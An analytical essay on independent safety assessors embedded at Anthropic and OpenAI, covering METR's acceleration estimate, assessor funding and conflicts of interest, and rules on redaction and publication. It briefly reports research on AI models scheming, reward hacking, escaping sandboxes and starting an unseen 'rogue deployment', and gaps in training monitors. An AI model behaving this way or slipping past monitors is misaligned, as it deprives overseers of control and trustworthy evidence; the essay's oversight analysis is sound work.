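News reports describe the funding differently. Constantin wrote that Anthropic was paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) gave a combined figure. Anthropic's announcement instead describes a five-year investment in "building capacity", to which each company expects to contribute at least $1 billion.

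A payment of $1 billion would be Accenture's fee. If the sum is instead an investment in capacity, Accenture would be putting in as much money as Anthropic, and Anthropic's share could also cover its own staff, secure offices and testing tools. Both companies said only that they expect to invest these sums. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the assessments directly. Anthropic has not published the fee.

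Even so, the scale is unusual. Anthropic's share is $200 million a year, which would pay for 400 assessors if each cost $500,000 a year, including computing. By comparison, Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI.

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that funding for this work should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. In a pooled system, several AI companies might pay into a common fund, and somebody else would choose and pay the assessors.

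Accenture was already doing a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model. Stanciuc calls Accenture the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture could therefore lose more than its assessment fee if it fell out with Anthropic.

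### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

While the companies were exchanging promises, METR was already working inside Anthropic. It was trying to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development, the subject Amodei had put first in his essay.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

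The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the new assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. At 40 hours a week per person, that is about 1,100 hours of work, less than a third of the time Apollo planned to spend at OpenAI.

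METR called the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists measurements from pretraining and RL, the computing power used in each, scores for internal models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic also shared a private version of its August risk report. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR had deep access to data, but less access overall than a research employee would have.

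### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen in two periods:

acceleration = (points gained per month since October 2025) / (points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

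METR calculated a figure of 1.9, meaning that a year of work since October 2025 produced nearly as much progress as two years had before. The result depends a good deal on METR's method.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
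| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.1, Anthropic would have made only about 13 months of progress at its old pace in a year, and at 2.9, nearly three years' worth. METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR didn't determine which was right, and the first explanation would weaken its main finding.

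Including the newest internal models raised the estimate substantially, from about 1.7, a figure in one of Anthropic's own system cards, to about 1.9. This correction required access to those models' scores. The scores of unreleased models also make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

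METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Its guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the company would be improving its models at about

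1 + (0.2 × 1) = 1.2

times the old rate. METR called the 80 per cent substantially uncertain. It is much less secure than the finding that progress has sped up, because scores can show a change in speed without showing what caused it.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this conclusion. Most of the published evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers. A company could double its progress on those tasks while improving more slowly at work that is harder to score, such as choosing which experiments to run.

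### What Anthropic had told the public

METR's most useful finding for the argument about embedded assessors may be a small one about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of 2. METR could compare this with the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

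METR used other figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Brinsa treats the gap between the two versions as the main story. That seems a little harsh, since Anthropic's public statement agreed with its central estimate. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these numbers, and the public statement did not indicate that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. An assessor who read only the public report could not have known this. An assessor with internal access could compare any company's public safety claims with what its staff believed at the time.

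The wording matters because Anthropic has set itself thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

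Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further on her own blog. She compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's review covered the July models, and Cotra was writing after METR had another three months of data, so the two judgements don't conflict.

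### The redactions and the response

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

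That is a reasonable aim, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down. A rival that learned which methods had doubled Anthropic's progress might copy them. But the public has only the AECI estimate, which METR relied on less than on undisclosed evidence. That evidence may not have been decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa reports that most, though not all, of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast.

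News coverage left out some of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was about capabilities on well-specified tasks and used a period that began in March 2024 as its baseline.

Specialists disagreed about whether the result was a surprise. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and noted that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a system card six weeks earlier. METR's headline number was higher than that minimum and came from people who did not work for Anthropic.

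Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and thought the redactions were an acceptable tradeoff, although he would have liked fewer. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full evidence. Lorica thought the central finding was significant despite its limits and made it more urgent for regulators to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

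### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Anthropic's two arrangements are so different that they need separate columns.

| | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage covered | Training, in general terms; the listed tasks are tests of models and safeguards | The pace of research up to October 2026 | Training and internal use |
| Type of assessor | Consulting firm that is also a large customer | Nonprofit, unpaid for this work | Four organisations that specialise in AI safety or interpretability |
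| Access | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | Selected models and data, and approved staff |
| Publication | No terms announced | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | Reports planned, with OpenAI redacting at least Transluce's |
| First result | None apparent by 5 December | 5 November 2026 | None apparent by 5 December |

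Anthropic's promise to Accenture looks better than OpenAI's agreements partly because it is less detailed. Altman's promise also looked generous until OpenAI had to specify which models, data and staff each assessor could use. Anthropic may keep its promise in full, but nobody can compare it fairly with OpenAI's programme until Anthropic publishes similar terms.

METR's assessment is a better guide to what Anthropic will allow in practice. It suggests that the company is willing to show outsiders sensitive data, including private estimates that don't quite match its public statements, but not to have most of that data published. It doesn't test the September pledge, because METR and Anthropic must have agreed on the assessment's terms before work began on 12 August.

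The companies have also chosen different questions. OpenAI's assessors will look mainly at whether its models misbehave and whether its tests and monitors would catch them. METR asked how fast Anthropic was progressing, and none of OpenAI's four projects measures OpenAI's pace. If AI is speeding up research at OpenAI as it seems to be at Anthropic, an assessor there would have less and less time to study each model before OpenAI trained its successor. METR's work provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's training rewards deception or reward hacking. Accenture's alignment assessments might provide more, if Accenture gets the training records.

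### What has begun, and who else has followed

Outsiders had worked inside both companies before any of the September pledges. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March and began its longer assessment there in August. People from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI over the summer.

The newer programmes have produced much less so far. Accenture does not appear to have announced when its people will start at Anthropic. At OpenAI, Transluce's review was just due to begin, and the scope of Apollo's review was still in dispute.

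So far, METR has had a part in every completed inside assessment described here, at both companies. This makes the assessments easier to compare, but how much outsiders learn could be limited by what a few overworked people can do. Accenture's money could help if it is spent on training more people to do this kind of work, though that will take time.

Google and Meta have given METR more limited access. Both took part in its *Frontier Risk Report*, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has run pilot assessments.

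None of these three companies appears to have announced its own embedded programme by 5 December. This is a little awkward for Meta, since Zuckerberg had proposed independent assessment as the alternative to slowing down.

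## Independence and payment

Anthropic is to pay Accenture for its assessments, whereas METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic without taking a fee. METR is probably the more independent of the two, but the fee is only part of the reason. A company can influence what an assessor concludes in several ways:

- by choosing the assessor
- by paying
- by setting the questions
- by ending the work early, or not inviting the assessor back
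- through other ties, such as a business deal or a job offer.

An assessor can be free of one of these influences but exposed to another. For instance, a company's choice of assessor can distort the result even if every candidate is honest and unpaid. Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that a company's agents will escape their sandbox next year at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 per cent, an average of 6 per cent. If the company knows their views, it can pick the researcher who estimates 2 per cent. The public will then get an honest report that is much more reassuring than a randomly chosen assessor would give on average.

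### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI chose all four of its embedded assessors. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends, and says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but OpenAI could also use them to reject a persistent critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if that had happened.

Control over the questions is more mixed. METR sets its own priorities, but OpenAI selected the training run. Apollo wrote the four claims about subversion, then argued with OpenAI over how much of the company's work those claims covered.

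Since November 2025, OpenAI's stated policy has been to offer all its outside assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, with no payment depending on the results. Some assessors decline. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and workspace. That kind of help is hard to refuse, because only OpenAI can provide computing time on its unreleased models.

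The rule on results prevents the crudest abuse, a bonus for a clean report. It doesn't remove the hope of being hired again. If a company renews an assessor's contract with probability *r* each time, the expected number of further contracts is

r / (1 − r)

An assessor can gain from being lenient even if no single payment depends on a result. If the company renews an assessor's contract 90 per cent of the time after a mild report and 60 per cent of the time after a harsh one, an assessor who is always mild can expect nine more contracts, compared with one and a half for an assessor who is always harsh. The same calculation applies to an unpaid assessor if the company renews access instead of a contract.

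Transluce is in roughly this position, because it may be finishing its report on the pilot while OpenAI is still deciding what to offer for the fuller assessment in early 2027. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. Its published terms include no rule on whether OpenAI can end the pilot early.

The plan's terms are public. By contrast, in the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the assessor is called a "Supplier" and the terms of the agreement are confidential. Readers of a report written under such a contract could not normally find out who set the questions.

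### Jobs, donors and products

OpenAI's November protocols for embedded assessments included rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, the time someone must wait before moving between a company and an organisation that assesses it. Brundage and colleagues want these periods to apply in both directions. An assessor who hopes to join OpenAI may judge it too leniently, and one who recently left OpenAI may be assessing her own work or her friends' work.

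The effect of such rules depends on how they define a conflict. The AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use at OpenAI, has a checklist that covers whether staff work for the company or its direct competitors while assessing it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that this misses recent jobs and pending offers. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

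In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was still "No". METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures. In another example, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's old job.

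The assessors have also had a large part in writing their own rules. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Their involvement is a reason to compare the standard with the rules in older fields, though it doesn't make the standard bad, and few others were trying to write one.

Donations also tie assessors to AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 6 per cent of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

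More than a third of Transluce's income came from people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies it might assess. Anthropic's staff gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's, so someone at OpenAI could suspect Transluce of being too harsh on OpenAI. Nobody has shown that these donors influenced Transluce's work, and the policy forbids funding that would give a donor editorial control.

Apollo has commercial interests. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a product team to build tools for monitoring AI agents. It expects AI safety to become a large market. Apollo has a reason to go easy on OpenAI, which could be a valuable customer, but it also has a reason to be alarming, since a report that AI agents need better monitoring would help it sell its tools.

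Apollo also worked with OpenAI on the training meant to stop o3 from scheming, and it describes the embedded pilot as building on that work. Apollo's staff know where the methods are weak, but they could end up assessing models that OpenAI trained with techniques they helped develop.

### Three hard cases

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches. The talks covered a possible purchase or partnership, and Altman was especially interested in the work of a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

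Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. That is some evidence that OpenAI's money doesn't decide what Goodfire does. But Goodfire may still accept a better offer, and any assessment fee is trivial next to $5 billion. Its owners would have to consider how a damaging public report might affect the next offer.

Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 rules out financial control by the company under assessment but not by its competitors, though the assessor would have to disclose a competitor's stake. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

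These ties would disqualify Goodfire from certifying that a training run was safe. They matter much less for its current role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. The risk is that OpenAI later cites Goodfire's presence as independent assurance.

The AI Evaluator Forum published minimum conditions in September under which an embedded assessor should not be owned or governed by an AI company, accept payment that depends on its findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the company. Accenture plainly fails the last condition because it is a very large customer of Anthropic and the two companies have a joint business group.

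Accenture has some advantages. Its staff rely on Claude, so it has a reason to want to know about faults. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, it could also survive losing Anthropic's business, whereas a small nonprofit might not survive losing its main source of access.

Financial auditing is a less reassuring comparison. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Andersen was large enough to survive losing Enron as a client, but the partners who handled its account had a great deal to lose. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

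METR takes no fee, but it can't study unreleased models unless a company gives it access. It assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, using access that OpenAI supplied, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Refusing payment doesn't reduce this dependence. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 cannot address.

The record so far is mildly encouraging, because METR and Apollo have both challenged companies they depend on. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for failing to support its conclusion, and in August Anthropic gave METR more access than before. Apollo has disputed OpenAI's terms in public during its own pilot. But outsiders can't see what an assessor left out or softened, so the published criticism is only part of the evidence.

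### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such arrangements matter comes from a study of factories in India. Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

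Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring auditors as before. For the other group, the researchers changed several things at once.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the readings | Usually nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random sample of the measurements |
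| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year, based on these back-checks |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles such as soot. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Out of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those reports (59 − 7), more than half, were false.

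Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time were also more truthful under the new terms. The plants then reduced their pollution, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

Because the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, the trial can't show how much payment mattered by itself. The history of bond ratings comes closer to isolating its effect. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) that during those years Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies, its ratings rose to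 match. The timing fits the explanation that charging companies made the agencies more generous, though this wasn't a randomised trial and other things may have changed in 1974.

### What carries over to AI

The most directly applicable finding is that auditors who worked in both groups were honest under one set of terms and dishonest under the other. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the good character of the people at METR or Apollo, however well deserved their reputations are.

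The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms competing for cheap, routine work, and false reports were normal. AI assessors often build their reputations by finding problems, and many of their staff and donors are very worried about AI. They may be biased towards overstating risks, which the trial didn't test.

Back-checks are also harder in AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again and compare the two numbers, but two honest and competent teams may disagree about whether training rewarded subversion. Some claims about AI are easier to check. A second team could repeat a drill to see whether a halt order works within 35 seconds, or stage the same 100 cases of misbehaviour and count the alerts. Back-checks and bonuses for accuracy could both start with claims like these. Such bonuses differ from the contingent payments that OpenAI rules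 out, because the assessor earns them for being right rather than for pleasing anyone.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, a supply of interchangeable auditors and a regulator that required the audits. Only a few companies train frontier models, and OpenAI invited its assessors voluntarily. If OpenAI disliked an assessor someone else had assigned, it could withdraw the invitation unless a law or binding promise prevented that.

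### Ways to make assessors more independent

Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture directly. If the companies sit on a pooled fund's board, they get back some of the control they gave up, and if a company can stop contributing after a harsh report, the money still depends on the findings. A compulsory levy fixed several years ahead would avoid both problems. A pool would do little for assessors that depend on companies for access, as METR does, because no fund can provide that access.

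A regulator could keep a list of qualified assessors and draw one at random for each job. The company could object on specific grounds, such as a security risk, and the regulator would decide whether the objection was fair. This would prevent the company from picking the most lenient of several honest assessors. The regulator would need to know enough to judge who is qualified, and to be free of political pressure to protect a leading domestic company.

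**Accreditation.** Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several levels of certificate and endorsements for particular specialities. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies, with the power to take accreditation away. This would give assessors something to lose. Suppose a lenient report is worth $1 million in future work, and a second team rechecks one report in five. If the recheck always exposes a false report, lying stops paying only when the loss *L* from exposure satisfies

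0.2 × L > $1 million

so L has to exceed $5 million. If the recheck exposes only half of false reports, L has to exceed $10 million. An assessor that loses its accreditation could easily lose that much, while one that merely has to publish a correction probably wouldn't.

**Having several assessors check the same claim** is the nearest thing to Gujarat's back-checks. OpenAI's first phase provides little of this, because each assessor has a different task. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let assessors explain publicly where their conclusions differ. The assessors also need to be independent of one another. Two groups with similar donors and friends may agree because they started from the same assumptions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and that many organisations in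 the field grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good.

### Too few assessors

The practical objection to strict rules is that they would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Barring assessors that take donations from AI company staff would exclude Transluce, and barring those that sell safety products would exclude Apollo. A ban on investment from OpenAI's rivals would exclude Goodfire if Anthropic still holds its stake. A ban on recent OpenAI employees could remove some of METR's most useful people, because somebody who has just left the company may be the only person on a team who knows which logs to ask for.

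This is a serious objection for now. A fully independent assessor that can't recognise reward hacking is worse than a slightly compromised one that can. Brundage and colleagues accept that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without losing quality, and suggest that organisations lacking some expertise could subcontract or work as a group. Several of the paper's authors worked at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, although new competitors would threaten them.

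The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as a conflict of interest. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion of a guideline but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects, as Bak-Coleman describes. This compromise would suit a field with few experts. At an AI assessor, a former OpenAI employee could help find the right records, and colleagues without that tie would decide what the records show.

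The shortage also gives the existing assessors some bargaining power. OpenAI has few credible organizations to choose from, and a public refusal by METR or Apollo would embarrass it. The assessors could ask OpenAI to agree on the terms of the next assessment, including access, before it sees the results of the current one. This would require no extra experts or new law. Transluce, for example, would settle the terms of the 2027 assessment before delivering its report on the pilot.

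## Who decides what is published

A company that controls an assessor's report can keep the findings from the public, even if the assessor is independent in every other way. In November 2025, OpenAI required its written approval for anything an assessor published, but by November 2026 it was asking for particular cuts instead.

### From approval to requests

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, an assessor could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing. The assessor also needed written permission to disclose confidential information, which OpenAI defined broadly to include the assessor's own work and the output of any model version or snapshot that OpenAI had not released by the planned publication date. A checkpoint is a snapshot, so an assessor would still have needed permission to disclose an earlier checkpoint's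 output after OpenAI released the finished model.

OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to published work by METR, Apollo and Irregular as examples. Under one excerpt, most duties of confidentiality end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. But the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which OpenAI could refuse approval. An assessor refused approval could not have fully explained the refusal, because the contract's terms were also confidential.

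On 12 September 2026, Altman went to the other extreme and promised assessors a right to publish. Amodei had said that assessors should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Neither phrase covers confidential evidence. Ahmad's principles of 22 September partly addressed it by giving companies time to fix a problem before publication and letting them request redactions, as Constantin reported.

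Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately sought significant control over what assessors could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that assessors could say when the cuts were large. Anthropic said that the assessors it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. Its terms for new firms, which may include Accenture, are close to OpenAI's old contract.

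Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. METR did not fully control what was published, however. When its report came out three weeks later, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The November terms, step by step

OpenAI's November agreements differ from one assessor to another. Apollo and Transluce have each described theirs in public, and under those terms a report goes through roughly these steps:

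1. The assessor writes the report. Transluce has editorial control over its own.
2. OpenAI reads it and may ask for the removal of confidential material. In Apollo's case, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion.
3. If the report reveals a problem that OpenAI could repair, publication may wait while OpenAI repairs it.
4. If they disagree about a cut, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern to the committee directly.
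5. The assessor publishes the report and can explain how the cuts affected it.

OpenAI probably has more power over redactions than the word "request" suggests. Transluce warns that redactions could limit how much evidence it can share, and it would have little reason to worry if it could refuse them. The published terms don't say what happens if the committee supports OpenAI and Transluce still objects.

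The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, which gives it the advantage of seeing exactly what OpenAI wants to cut. But it is part of OpenAI's governance, so the public would find it easier to trust an outside arbitrator sworn to secrecy.

According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable. Without this rule, the published reports could be misleading as a group even if each one were honest. Suppose assessors complete ten projects, six with favourable results and four without. If OpenAI blocks three of the four unfavourable reports, the public sees seven reports. Of those, 86 per cent are favourable, compared with 60 per cent of all ten.

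The rule is hard to enforce because evidence of a failure inside OpenAI will nearly always be both confidential and unfavourable. One fair test is whether OpenAI would have cut the same detail from a favourable report. For example, OpenAI has published figures on how well its monitor rates misbehaviour, so it would struggle to argue that an assessor's lower figure for the same monitor was a trade secret.

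Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, because the September plan was meant to let outsiders assess models they had not been able to examine. Under these terms, if Transluce had found that the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was deceptive, it could have told the committee but not the public.

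OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", which can delay publication, but Transluce's account of its agreement doesn't give a maximum number of days. As a rough guide, Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* normally limits the delay to 60 days for security flaws in public systems, unless both sides agree to wait longer while the developer works on a fix. Binding agreements take precedence over the policy, so OpenAI's terms could override it.

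A developer can release a model well within 60 days of giving assessors access to it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 just 12 days after Apollo first received a checkpoint. If Apollo had reported a flaw on the first day and waited 60 days to publish, customers would have been using the model for nearly seven weeks before they learned of the flaw.

Transluce's policy treats deception and other flaws in behaviour differently from security holes. Transluce considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would help or harm the public. This seems right, because a company can repair a broken shutdown system within days, but nobody may know how to fix a model's tendency to deceive, in which case a delay mostly protects the company.

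### Attestation

Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days during training. Apollo could check the monitor's records for a gap and, if it finds one, report it on that basis. If it can't find the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that Apollo heard something relevant to its conclusion but could not use it.

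Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and speak loosely about systems they don't run, so an assessor should check what they say. That is a decent reason for a rule like this, but OpenAI could make the same check without a veto, for instance by publishing its own correction next to the employee's account.

The veto matters more when assessors have less access. An assessor who can search incident records and old messages can often confirm an engineer's remark without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI's assessors have no access to Slack. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the engineer may have been wrong, or the remark may have been true but commercially sensitive or embarrassing.

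### Apollo's right to describe its limits

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Apollo can report which questions it couldn't assess, which attestations OpenAI refused, and how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The right has already been useful because it let Apollo dispute the pilot's scope in public, so readers of Apollo's eventual reports will know to ask what it did not see.

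Apollo could make its reports more informative by giving numbers. A reader learns little from "OpenAI declined some attestations." If readers knew that OpenAI had declined nine of 12, eight of them about the same monitor, they would have good reason to doubt any claim that relied on that monitor.

### A failed claim with confidential evidence

An invented case shows how the different rules would apply. OpenAI claims that its monitors check every rollout in a training run. An assessor finds that 12 per cent of the rollouts passed through a server the monitors didn't cover, so the claim is false. The evidence is in logs that reveal how OpenAI organises its training. An engineer says the team has known about the server since June. The model is for internal use only.

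| Rules | What readers would see |
|---|---|
| Contract excerpts, November 2025 | Nothing, unless OpenAI approved it in writing. The model is unreleased, so even the conclusion is confidential. |
| Altman's promise, 12 September | The conclusion, and probably the 12 per cent. A bare right to publish doesn't settle whether the logs could appear. |
| OpenAI's principles, 22 September | The conclusion, after OpenAI had time to cover the server. The figure and the logs might be missing. |
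| Apollo's terms, November | The conclusion, perhaps after a delay, with an explanation of how any cuts weakened the report. The engineer's remark would appear only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo confirmed it another way. Otherwise Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined. |
| Transluce's terms, November | Nothing about this model. The Safety and Security Committee would get the full finding. |

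Apollo's terms are a big improvement on the old contract because the public would learn that the claim was false, though it might not learn how far it was from the truth. In a run of 10 million rollouts, 12 per cent is 1.2 million unmonitored rollouts. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, there would be only 1,000, but the published conclusion could be identical. OpenAI and the assessor could agree to publish a range, such as "between 5 and 20 per cent", which would tell the public a good deal about the risk without revealing much about the servers.

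The engineer's remark is the part most likely to be left out of the published report. If the team really had known since June, OpenAI would have a problem with its management as well as its monitoring.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About six weeks before OpenAI announced its rules on attestation, news broke that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

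OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and called what happened a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations or publicly connect the dismissals with METR.

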